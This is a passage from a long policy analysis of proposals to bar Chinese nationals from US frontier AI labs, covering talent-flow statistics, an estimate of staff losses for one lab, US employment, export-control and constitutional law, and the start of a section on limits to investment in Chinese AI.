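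Two teams have since counted authors from the 2025 conference. The Economist sampled 600 papers. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, traced about 40% of all authors. It used career histories that researchers enter on the conference's submission platform, according to Stan (2026), *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

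| Count | Authors traced | First degree in China | Working for American institutions or in the US | Chinese-educated share of that American group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2019 | 675 | 29% | 59% | 27% |
| MacroPolo, 2022 | 867 | 47% | 42% | 38% |
| The Economist, 2025 | Almost 4,000 | 51% | 32% | 35% |
| Carnegie, 2025 | 10,280 | 57% | 34% | Up 4 points since 2022 |

China's share of the world's leading researchers has nearly doubled since 2019, while the share working in the United States has fallen to about a third. The share of leading researchers in the United States with a first degree from China (last column) matters most for a bar, and it has changed little since 2022. It is now about 42% if Carnegie's four-point rise started from MacroPolo's 38%.

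A rule against all foreigners would affect more researchers. Of the roughly 3,500 authors in Carnegie's sample who work in the United States, only 34% took their first degree there, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar result with a broader definition, estimating that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, as Just Security reported.

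Second-hand versions of these numbers often conflict. Khawam and Schnabel cite MacroPolo for the claims that 38% of recent conference authors worldwide studied in China and that 72% of the Chinese-educated work at American institutions. Both figures appear on *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a web page that carries MacroPolo's name but contradicts its 2023 report. The page says 11% of Chinese-educated researchers stay in China, whereas Carnegie found 69%. MacroPolo's own 38% was for researchers in the United States, not worldwide. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* wrongly reports The Economist's 35% with a Chinese degree as 35% who are Chinese.

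### Why a first degree is a poor guide to citizenship

Sheehan and Zhuang call the country of a first degree a "rough proxy" for origin. If Jun, the naturalised American, and Lian, the green-card holder, went to university in China, all these datasets would count them as Chinese, though most of the proposals would spare them both. A Chinese citizen who came to Michigan for university at 18 would count as American but could lose her job under the proposals. Like Mahmood's figure, the datasets don't show how many of the Chinese-educated still depend on a visa.

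The conference is also an imperfect guide to who works at the labs. Carnegie's sample has too many academics and too few people from industry. The Economist adds that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work at companies that publish little.

There is little evidence from inside the labs. According to a leaked list of the researchers at Meta's Superintelligence Lab, half of them came from China. But when The Economist looked up 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, only 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution. Those credits included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers may be higher.

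### Who has left so far

In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 Chinese-educated researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had been at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Between those years, the United States had run most of the China Initiative and both countries had closed their borders during the pandemic.

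Earlier CSET research found similar retention. *Voices of Innovation* found that 87% of the leading foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers it studied were still at an American institution in September 2022. CSET also found that 91% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still in the country five years later.

But a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

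Surveys give a gloomier picture than the follow-up. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

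Xie and colleagues surveyed a non-random sample for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that campaigns on these issues, and they warn that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. Nearly as many respondents blamed anti-Asian violence for feeling unsafe as blamed fear of government investigation.

To measure actual departures, the same team traced changes of address on 2.3 million scientific papers. It compared the number of scientists returning to China each year with the level in 2005–2010:

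| Scientists returning to China | By 2018, when the China Initiative began | In 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 4 to 5 times the earlier level | 5 to 6 times, except in the life sciences |
| Experienced (25 or more papers) | 3 to 4 times | 5 to 6 times, except in the life sciences |

The increase was well under way before 2018, so the China Initiative can explain only part of it. Xie and colleagues also stress that returnees are a very small share of Chinese-American scientists in the United States.

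Another count, by a Stanford centre, covers scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and then left. Their number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to the Korean news article *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*. Two-thirds of the 2021 group went to mainland China or Hong Kong.

The numbers in AI are smaller but rising. Three specialist headhunters told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had helped about 30 researchers move from the United States to China in the previous 12 months, up from fewer than ten the year before. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent in December 2025 and now runs its language-model and AI infrastructure teams.

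Everyone in these studies was free to stay in their field in America, so the 87% figure is a poor guide to what Wei would do after losing his job. It is a better guide to how Lian and Jun might react if they kept theirs.

### Researchers who never arrive

The larger loss may be people who decide not to come. In Carnegie's data, the share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Ma and Yang put this down to China's booming AI industry and to tighter American visa rules, especially for graduate students in science. A careers adviser at Tsinghua University in Beijing told the Financial Times that about 20% of its engineering graduates now apply to American doctoral programmes, down from about half before the pandemic.

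Other American policies push in the same direction. The Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. In November 2026 Ma called in The Washington Post for an end to Trump's first-term limits on Chinese graduate students, arguing that American progress at the frontier depends heavily on researchers from China (凤凰网, *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作*, 2026).

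Barring Chinese nationals from the labs would probably add to the decline, since the chance of a job at a company like OpenAI is one reason to spend five years on an American doctorate. The effect would be slow and would not show up in any lab's count of dismissed staff.

### Where displaced staff would go

If Wei lost his job under a bar, he would not necessarily leave the country. A worker on an H-1B visa usually has up to 60 days to find a new employer, change status or leave. Wei could join an American company that does not train frontier models, or a university. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up found that 87 researchers had stayed in the country, 40 of them as professors. Advocates of a bar can fairly say that it would move such people away from the secrets without sending them to a rival. The United States would still lose their work on its best models, but students and other companies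 would benefit from their skills.

Third countries would also compete for barred researchers. Singapore's two main universities are now among the 20 workplaces with the most authors in Carnegie's data, and South Korea's KAIST ranks third.

A lab might also try to keep its people by moving them abroad. The economist Britta Glennon studied this in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), using the 2004 cut in the annual H-1B cap from 195,000 to 65,000. American multinationals that depended on the visas responded by hiring more people at their foreign offices, particularly in Canada, India and China. She estimated that firms hired about 0.4 people abroad for each visa they failed to get, and that the most international firms hired about 0.9.

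Her study is a good guide to the effects of a visa fee but a weaker guide to those of a nationality bar. A firm that cannot get a visa for a Chinese engineer can employ him in Toronto on the same project. A bar on access would stop the lab from showing him its secrets there too, unless Congress wrote the rule to cover only American sites. He could still do less sensitive work in Toronto, so some jobs might move.

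### The Qian Xuesen analogy

Critics of restrictions often cite the deported rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. Officials withdrew his security clearance in 1950 and then stopped him from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in 1955, during talks about Americans held in China.

The comparison is weak in two respects. First, a bar on lab jobs would not deport anyone. Second, one more returnee would add much less now, because 41% of the leading AI researchers in Carnegie's sample already work in China, whereas in 1955 the country had very few people who could lead a rocket programme.

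Qian's case counts against one assumption behind barring Chinese nationals, that a researcher is dangerous mainly because of the particular secrets he knows. Qian's secrets were five years old when he arrived in China, but China gained someone who could choose a direction, train engineers and run a large programme. A lab cannot remove those abilities by cancelling an employee's access.

### Beijing's own travel limits

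Chinese officials also treat AI researchers as a national asset, and their travel restrictions may discourage some from returning. By May 2026, officials had begun requiring selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority.

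China has since widened the limits. Investment rules in force since 1 July restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in September officials told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children would need approval even for short trips.

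New exit rules also took effect on 15 September. They let officials bar returning citizens from leaving China for six months to three years if those citizens committed illegal acts abroad that harmed national security or interests, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). No report suggests that working for an American lab counts as such an act, but the uncertainty might make a researcher reluctant to visit home.

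Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* argues that these limits could discourage Chinese researchers abroad from going back. That seems plausible, especially for those with children at American schools. Officials would also particularly want to keep a researcher from a frontier lab in the country. But the headhunters' count of 30 moves mostly predates the limits, and nobody has published a later one.

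If these rules have made returning to China less attractive, more displaced researchers would stay in America or choose a third country, and China would gain less from a bar. An exit ban also gives Chinese officials another way to put pressure on an employee who visits China, which is the danger that advocates of a bar have in mind.

### DeepSeek's home-grown researchers

How much China would gain from a returnee depends partly on how much its labs still need American training. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of 271 of the 356 people who wrote seven main DeepSeek papers. Of those 271, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions.

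Another 80 DeepSeek contributors had spent some time at an American institution, and most of them now work in China. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, from the first round of the research, found that 63% of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

DeepSeek's record shows that a Chinese lab can train competitive models with a mostly home-grown staff, though foreign experience may still help. The 80 researchers with American ties were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole recorded careers in China, a smaller share than in the full group.

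The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. Both findings may be right, because someone can work or visit abroad without earning a degree there, and the two groups may contain different people.

The less China depends on American training, the less difference a bar would make, because Chinese labs would gain less from both expelled researchers and stolen methods. An exception is the newest unpublished work, which Chinese labs could not learn from graduates trained in China.

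### An estimate for one lab

Suppose a lab employs 1,000 researchers. The counts above and a few assumptions give a rough idea of how many it would lose.

- The lab's researchers resemble the leading researchers in the United States, so 660 took their first degree abroad, including 380 in China.
- Everyone who took a first degree abroad came to the United States as a citizen of that country, and nobody else is a foreigner.
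- Half of those 660 have neither citizenship, a green card nor refugee protection. This is a guess, so the table also shows 30% and 70%.
- Fifty researchers can move the model's weights or disable its safeguards, and Chinese nationals are as common among them as among the rest.

| Rule | 30% still on visas | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign persons | 198 | 330 | 462 |
| No Chinese nationals without green cards | 114 | 190 | 266 |
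| The same rule, if only 15% of researchers studied in China, as in the GPT-5 credits | 45 | 75 | 105 |
| No Chinese nationals without green cards in the 50 most sensitive jobs | 6 | 10 | 13 |

On the middle assumption, the lab would lose a third of its researchers under a rule barring all foreign persons, and about a fifth under a rule barring Chinese nationals without green cards. The narrowest rule would affect ten people, whom the lab could move to other work.

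The result depends heavily on which jobs count as sensitive. If the rule covered everyone who queries unreleased models, it would apply to most of the research staff, and the number would rise from ten to nearly 190.

Some colleagues whom the rule spared might also leave. In the middle column, 190 researchers who studied in China have green cards or citizenship. If 13% of them left, as in Sheehan and Zhuang's six-year follow-up, the lab would lose another 25, though some would have gone anyway. If 61% left, the share in the Xie survey who had considered leaving, it would lose 116. The lower figure is closer to how people have behaved so far, but they have never faced a formal ban at their own workplace.

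### Whether a smaller team would be enough

Advocates of a bar can reply that a lab does not need everyone it employs. A core of 31 people worked on all seven of the DeepSeek papers. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research, so a small group of trusted researchers with many AI agents might do what once took hundreds of people, and it would be easier to monitor.

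The argument that a lab could manage with fewer researchers is stronger than it would have been two years ago, but it has gaps. DeepSeek's core researchers worked alongside hundreds of other authors. If AI agents can do most of the routine work, the people who decide what the agents should try become more valuable, and a nationality rule would remove some of those people too. Each remaining researcher would also have access to more of the lab's secrets, so a single spy among them could do more damage.

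Companies treat leading researchers as hard to replace. Meta has offered $100 million bonuses to hire some from rivals, according to Tom's Hardware. If a bar covered every American frontier lab, no lab could hire Chinese nationals from another to replace the staff it lost, and all of them would have to compete for the people who remained.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

The most useful missing figure, and the easiest to get, is how many researchers of each citizenship and immigration status labs employ at each level of access. Labs could report this to Congress. It would replace the guess that half are still on visas, which can more than double the estimate. In April, Banks asked for part of this data, but only for Chinese nationals.

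Anthropic could compare resignations and rejected job offers among its foreign and American researchers before and after the June order shut foreign staff out of two models. A clear rise in departures after only two and a half weeks would be a serious warning.

To test the claim about small teams, a lab could ask ten researchers with AI agents to repeat a project that took a hundred people, without access to the original team's results, and see how far they got.

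Finally, someone could repeat Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up with the researchers who had papers at the 2022 conference and record which of them had lost a job or a visa. If most of those people had moved to Chinese labs, a bar would harm the United States far more than one would expect from the number of jobs alone. The harm would be much smaller if most had moved to American universities.

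## Whether a nationality bar would be lawful

A lab that chose on its own not to hire Chinese nationals would probably break at least one employment law. Most such laws allow the exclusion when the federal government requires it, and the Constitution leaves Congress wide freedom to make rules for noncitizens.

### The immigration act

The most direct obstacle for a lab is section 1324b of the immigration act, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*. It prohibits an employer with more than three workers from dismissing or refusing to hire a "protected individual" because of their citizenship status. Congress passed it in 1986 along with the first penalties for employing unauthorised workers, because lawmakers feared that employers would respond by refusing to hire anyone who seemed foreign.

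The term covers American citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders. It does not cover people on work visas, so section 1324b would not stop a lab from turning away Wei, the Chinese citizen on a work visa.

The act protects Lian, who has a green card, only for a time. Green-card holders can usually apply for citizenship after five years, and they lose this protection if they do not apply within six months of becoming eligible. If Lian got her green card in January 2020 and never applied, she lost the protection in about July 2025. The Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision* therefore lists only "recent" permanent residents among those covered. The deadline probably matters more to Chinese citizens than to most, because they would lose their Chinese citizenship by becoming American, as Lian and Jun would.

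An employer may discriminate by citizenship status if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. It may also prefer an American to a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified. A lab that concentrated on hiring Americans, as Palmer Luckey and Shaun Maguire urged, could use that preference to choose between equally qualified applicants, but not to reject every green-card holder.

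Section 1324b covers recruitment, hiring and dismissal, but not pay or assignments. If a lab kept Lian on staff but took her off unreleased models, she would have to rely on other laws. The statute sets small fines for a first violation, from $250 to $2,000 per person before adjustment for inflation. But a judge can also order the lab to hire the person and pay lost wages from as far back as two years before the person filed a charge. For a leading researcher, those wages could run to millions of dollars.

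### Title VII and national origin

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects everyone who works in the United States from discrimination by national origin, but it does not mention citizenship. The Supreme Court considered the difference in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973). A Texas clothing maker that hired only American citizens had rejected Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio. The Court ruled for the company, defining national origin as the country where a person was born or from which their ancestors came. More than 96% of the company's San Antonio workers were of Mexican ancestry, so its rule was clearly not keeping out people of Mexican origin.

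The ruling helps a lab that hires only Americans more than one that excludes only Chinese citizens. The justices added that a citizenship rule is illegal if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the same test in guidelines reproduced by CustomsMobile. A bar on Chinese nationals would let a lab keep a Canadian on a work visa but not Wei, and nearly everyone it excluded would have been born in China or have Chinese ancestors.

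A lab could reply that it objects to a legal tie to Beijing, not to anyone's origin, since it still employs Jun, the naturalised American from Chengdu, and Grace, who was born in Ohio to parents of Chinese descent. A federal appeals court accepted a similar distinction in *Fortino v. Quasar* (1991), after a Japanese-owned electronics company dismissed American managers but spared Japanese citizens on temporary assignment. But a treaty entitled Japanese companies to choose their own citizens as executives in America, and an American lab that excluded Chinese citizens would have no treaty to rely on.

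Title VII's national-security exception would not cover a lab's own policy. It applies when a job is subject to a security requirement under a federal statute or executive order and the person has not met that requirement. A lab could rely on it to refuse someone who lacks a clearance the government requires. Title VII also lets an employer treat national origin as a job qualification where it is truly necessary, but the EEOC's guidelines call for a strict reading of that exception.

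Unlike section 1324b, Title VII covers how a lab treats people after hiring them. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer has to show only "some harm", which need not be serious. A researcher whom a lab moved from work on its next model to work on its billing system could probably show that.

### Section 1981 and California law

Section 1981, which Congress passed after the Civil War, gives "all persons" in the country the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts, as white citizens have. The Supreme Court has read it to forbid discrimination by ancestry and ethnic characteristics, so Jun and Grace could sue under it if a lab distrusted them for being Chinese. Section 1981 sets no limit on damages, whereas Title VII limits them, apart from lost pay, to $300,000 a person even for the largest employers.

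It is less clear whether section 1981 would help Wei. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether it forbids private employers to discriminate against non-citizens. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, has read it as protecting non-citizens, and in 2024 also allowed an American who accused Meta of preferring visa holders to sue under it. But a lab that still hired Canadians could argue that it had discriminated by nationality rather than against foreigners in general, and courts have usually held that section 1981 does not cover national origin by itself.

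California's Fair Employment and Housing Act forbids employers with at least five workers from discriminating by race, ancestry or national origin. State regulations also forbid discrimination by immigration status unless federal immigration law requires it. This gives Wei an argument that section 1324b does not. The act makes an exception for security regulations issued by the federal or state government but, like Title VII, it makes none for a company's own security rules.

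### What the enforcers say

The Justice Department told employers in 2023 that export rules do not justify a nationality bar, although they restrict what foreigners may see. Its fact sheet, last revised as *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), points out that the export regulations contain no hiring requirements. An employer may need a licence before showing a foreign person controlled technology, but it should not advertise the job as open only to citizens. The department also advises employers to check export status only for jobs that involve controlled items.

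The department published the fact sheet in April 2023 with a settlement in which General Motors agreed to pay $365,000. The department said the carmaker had made green-card holders show an unexpired foreign passport before it would employ them. It said the company had also demanded unnecessary documents from new foreign staff by combining its export checks with the form that proves a person may work in the country. General Motors had to separate the two checks, retrain its staff and accept monitoring.

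The settlement suggests that a lab wanting to exclude Lian would have trouble establishing her citizenship. Export law treats her as an American, so it gives her employer no reason to ask which country's passport she holds. A lab that asked every green-card holder for a passport to find the Chinese citizens would be doing what General Motors was accused of in the case it paid to settle.

Those documents date from the Biden administration. The department has since marked its General Motors announcement as archived and possibly outdated, but it is not known to have withdrawn the fact sheet. In August 2023 it also sued SpaceX for refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum, but dropped the case in early 2025.

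The department now mostly uses section 1324b to protect American workers against employers who prefer visa holders. In August 2026 OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle such a case, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*. Investigators said that when OpenAI sponsored foreign employees for green cards, it left the jobs off its public careers page, demanded paper applications and advertised on late-night radio. The case concerned fewer than ten jobs, and HR Dive reported that the companies denied the allegations. By 20 October the department had reached its 15th such settlement, a $5 million agreement with the grocery-delivery company Instacart, according to Blaze Media's *Major company pays millions after making Americans jump through hoops for jobs* (2026).

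The EEOC has moved in the same direction. It removed a section on citizenship discrimination from its web page and added references to "American workers", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination*. But its 2016 guidance on national origin remains in effect, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*. Both agencies also have fewer people to bring cases. Human Rights Watch's *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026) found that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost about 75% of its lawyers and that the EEOC's staff was at its smallest in more than 40 years.

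Wei could therefore expect little help from the federal government if a lab rejected him, but he could still sue or complain to California's civil rights agency. The lab would also have to consider later administrations and juries, since employees generally have four years to sue under section 1981.

### How export law decides what foreign staff may see

The government's clearest existing power over a lab's foreign staff is the deemed-export rule. It covers only foreign persons, a term that the export regulations define partly by reference to section 1324b. The usual justification for exempting green-card holders and refugees is that they have settled in the United States. The exemption also avoids a conflict for employers, since a company would struggle to comply if section 1324b required it to consider such a person for a job and the export rule forbade it to show them the work.

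The Commerce Department, which controls exports of most commercial technology, goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The State Department, which controls military technology, counts every citizenship a person has ever held. If a researcher born in Wuhan later became a Canadian citizen, Commerce would treat them as Canadian, while State would treat them as both Canadian and Chinese.

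When a lab applies for a licence to share controlled technology with a Chinese national, Commerce usually consults the Defense, State and Energy departments, which have 30 days to respond. Officials are supposed to decide within 90 days or refer the dispute upwards. For technology controlled on national-security grounds, they consider whether sharing it would contribute significantly to China's military and whether the work is civilian. The lab can appeal within Commerce, but Congress exempted most export decisions from ordinary court review.

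Under the arms regulations, a license for Wei would almost always be denied, even if he has a clean record. Congress wrote much of this policy of denial into law after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, though a president can waive the restrictions. Neither department's rules forbid a lab from employing him on other work.

### Whether a model counts as controlled technology

Export law restricts a lab's foreign staff only if what they see is controlled, and much of what advocates of a bar want to protect probably isn't controlled.

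**Training methods.** The Commerce Department's control list names particular technologies, such as those for making advanced chips. No entry is known to cover general methods for training language models. A colleague would usually not need a licence to explain to Wei how to train a model more cheaply, although this is the kind of secret that the people Harris and Harris interviewed most feared losing.

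**Model weights.** In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful unpublished models on the export control list, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Even if officials restored it, they would have to decide whether weights count as object code, which only machines can read. People can't read weights either, and the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. If weights counted as object code, sending them to Shanghai could require a licence even though giving a copy to a Chinese employee in San Francisco would not.

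**Outputs.** The Just Security article argues that a model's answers can be controlled technology and that lawyers must judge this case by case. A marketing email or an explanation found in published textbooks would not be controlled, but detailed, unpublished instructions for making a missile part could be. A lab often cannot tell in advance which rules, if any, will apply to an answer.

In its June letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department controlled access to the model regardless of what it produced. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued. No court is known to have ruled on whether using a model "releases" technology.

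The Commerce Department could remove much of this doubt by adding unpublished training methods or weights to the control list, since the 2018 export-control statute requires officials to identify emerging technologies that need protection. Such a rule could bar Wei from nearly all frontier research unless he got a licence. It would not affect Lian, because the statute treats permanent residents as Americans.

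### What the Constitution allows Washington to do

Courts give the federal government much more freedom than states or employers to treat non-citizens differently. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that denied some Medicare benefits to permanent residents who had lived in the country for less than five years. The justices asked only whether the distinction was reasonable, writing that "Congress regularly makes rules that would be unacceptable if applied to citizens."

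The government can also single out particular nationalities. During the Tehran hostage crisis, it ordered Iranian students to report to immigration officials and prove they were obeying the terms of their visas. A federal appeals court upheld the order in *Narenji v. Civiletti* (1979). In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld limits on entry from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim, because the government had given a sufficient national-security reason. Advocates of a bar can rely on both cases, but neither concerned dismissing people from private jobs.

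*Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, decided on the same day as *Mathews*, limits who in the government may make such a rule. The Civil Service Commission, which managed federal hiring, barred non-citizens from most government jobs. Five Chinese permanent residents challenged the rule and won, by five votes to four. The majority held that the commission could not justify the rule on foreign-policy grounds, because foreign policy was not its responsibility. Within months President Gerald Ford imposed nearly the same restriction by executive order, and lower courts upheld it.

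The case would give Wei little protection from a bar that Congress passed, the president ordered, or the Commerce Department based on its export powers. It would be more useful against an agency with no security role that added a nationality test to its grants or contracts.

The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process to everyone in the country, but it mainly concerns how officials treat individuals, so Congress can usually restrict a whole class of people without giving each one a hearing. If officials declared Wei personally dangerous, he would have a stronger claim to know why. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court sided with an engineer who had lost his clearance, and then his job at a Navy contractor, because of statements by informants he could not question. It held that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised that procedure. The same issue could arise if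 officials refused someone a waiver because of secret evidence.

This deference does not extend to American citizens. Courts would apply their strictest test to a federal rule that excluded Jun or Grace because of Chinese birth or ancestry, and the government would have to show that no narrower measure would protect the secrets. In *Schneider v. Rusk* (1964), the Supreme Court struck down a law that took citizenship from naturalised Americans who lived for three years in their country of birth. The majority wrote that Congress could not assume that naturalised citizens were "less reliable and bear less allegiance to this country than do the native born". That reasoning comes very close to rejecting the argument that Jun's origins make him a risk.

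A rule that never mentions ancestry can still be unconstitutional if officials adopted it to exclude people of Chinese descent. Challengers would have to prove that motive, for example with lawmakers' statements or unusual steps in passing the rule.

### What the Florida cases add

The most relevant recent rulings concern two Florida laws from 2023. Both laws apply to people domiciled (permanently settled) in China or six other countries, and exempt American citizens and permanent residents.

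One of the laws, SB 846, requires public universities to get state approval before making certain agreements with such people, including employment agreements. Florida International University offered two Chinese doctoral students, Zhipeng Yin and Zhen Guo, teaching posts that paid $27,510 a year and covered their tuition. Relying on the offers, Guo moved to Miami from China and Yin moved there from New York. The university then put the jobs on hold, and the two students sued.

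Magistrate Judge Eduardo Sanchez concluded that Florida's law probably conflicted with federal immigration and foreign-affairs powers. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Report and Recommendation on the Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he wrote that federal officials interview visa applicants and refuse those who intend to spy. Federal rules also treat a teaching post as part of a foreign student's course. Florida was in effect overriding a decision the federal government had already made.

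In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) blocked the law where it kept students from taking jobs that their federal visas already allowed. Florida appealed, arguing that federal law does not override its own, according to WUSF (2025). ACLU of Florida's *Yin v. Diaz* reports that the appeals court narrowed the order to cover only the plaintiffs and scheduled argument for April 2026. No ruling on the appeal was known by early December.

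The other law, SB 264, restricts buying property and makes some owners register it. According to the ACLU's *Shen v. Simpson*, a panel of the Eleventh Circuit temporarily protected two Chinese buyers in February 2024 because it thought federal law probably overrode the restriction. A different panel ruled 2–1 for Florida in November 2025, and the plaintiffs dropped the case the next month.

The panel did not decide whether the purchase ban was lawful, because it found that no plaintiff had shown the ban would affect them. Yifan Shen, for instance, was in Florida on a work visa but planned to stay, so the judges considered her domiciled there, not in China. On that reading, a rule about people "domiciled in China" would not cover Wei if he hoped to settle in America.

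In *Yifan Shen v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit refused to block the registration rule while the case continued, because it thought the plaintiffs were unlikely to win. The majority's reasons would help defend a federal bar. It held that domicile is not the same as national origin. Because the rule exempted permanent residents, the majority required only a rational reason for it, and accepted national security as one. It also relied on *Terrace v. Thompson*, a 1923 ruling that let Washington state keep Japanese immigrants from owning land. The dissenting judge thought later cases had undermined that ruling, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *No Injunction Against Florida Alien Ownership Law*.

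Advocates of barring Chinese nationals from frontier labs would do much better to seek a federal law than a state one. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and the federal government has already approved Wei's visa for that particular job. Courts also usually apply their strictest test when a state discriminates against permanent residents such as Lian, but not when Congress does.

### Four people, three decision-makers

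In the table, each member of the imagined team is excluded from all work at a frontier lab, Wei and Lian because of their Chinese citizenship and Jun and Grace because of their Chinese birth or descent. No current proposal would exclude Jun or Grace on those grounds. In the middle column, the president or an agency orders the exclusion under existing law and the lab obeys.

| Person | Lab alone | Lab under a federal order | Act of Congress |
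|---|---|---|---|
| Wei (work visa) | Probably unlawful; low confidence | Probably lawful for controlled technology; doubtful for all work | Probably lawful; fairly high confidence |
| Lian (green card) | Unlawful; high confidence | Probably unlawful; moderate confidence | Probably lawful; low confidence |
| Jun (naturalised) | Unlawful; very high confidence | Unconstitutional; very high confidence | Unconstitutional; very high confidence |
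| Grace (born American) | Unlawful; very high confidence | Unconstitutional; very high confidence | Unconstitutional; very high confidence |

For Wei, much depends on how the lab words its policy. A lab that refused to hire anyone on a visa would have a better defence under Title VII than one that refused only Chinese citizens, because it would not be choosing between national origins, but it would still have to defend the policy under section 1981 and California law.

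A federal order covering Lian would need a legal basis other than export law. The president could try the emergency-powers law used to ban trading in some Chinese shares, but that law concerns transactions and property, and no president is known to have used it to keep permanent residents out of private jobs. If the lab obeyed the order and a court later struck it down, the lab could argue that section 1324b excuses employers who obey an executive order. The lab would not have that defence if officials had only made an informal request, because the section excuses only discrimination that the government requires.

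Congress has more room to act, but the closest precedent would not cover Lian. The restriction on Chinese citizens at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, which Ambrose described, exempts permanent residents and applies to government sites. A law that barred Lian from a private company would go further on both points. The government's lawyers would cite *Mathews*, which also concerned permanent residents, and Lian's would answer that losing one's profession is much worse than waiting for a medical benefit.

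### What no court has decided

Courts have not decided several of these points, partly because employers tend to settle with the government and many employees have agreed to take disputes to private arbitration.

- **One-country bars under Title VII.** No court is known to have decided whether an American company discriminates by national origin when it excludes the citizens of a single rival state for security reasons. A ruling for employers would let labs exclude Wei without waiting for Congress, unless section 1981 or California law stopped them.
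- **Models and export law.** The courts have not settled whether weights are technology or object code, or whether using a model releases technology. Until they do, the Commerce Department can send another lab a letter like Anthropic's, and the lab will have to choose between obeying and risking prosecution.
- **Permanent residents in private jobs.** The Supreme Court has never considered a federal law that kept permanent residents of one nationality out of private work.
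- **Waivers.** If a bar allowed exceptions, a court would have to decide how much of the evidence an applicant could see. The D.C. Circuit's ruling for Hesai, the laser-sensor maker on the Pentagon's list, suggests at least the unclassified part, but Hesai was challenging a public accusation, and an applicant would be asking for a favour.

A dismissed researcher could raise most of these questions in court. The Florida home buyers and the people who challenged a similar Texas law failed because they could not show that the laws would affect their purchases, but someone who has lost a job has plainly suffered an injury.

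## Whether withholding capital slows Chinese AI

The United States has limited American investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025. Any effect is hard to find, because most American money had left before the limits began, and since April 2026 the Chinese government has been turning away much of what remained.

### How much American money there was

American investors joined 401 funding deals for Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of the total, according to a count by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, cited in *U.S. investors have plowed billions into China’s AI sector, report shows*. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money that went into Chinese AI companies in those years.

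The 37% figure overstates the American contribution because it includes other investors' money in the same rounds. If a California fund puts $5 million into a $100 million round, CSET counts the full $100 million. CSET could not tell how much of the $40.2 billion raised in these rounds was American. It found that 91% of the American deals were venture investments, the kind most likely to come with advice and contacts.

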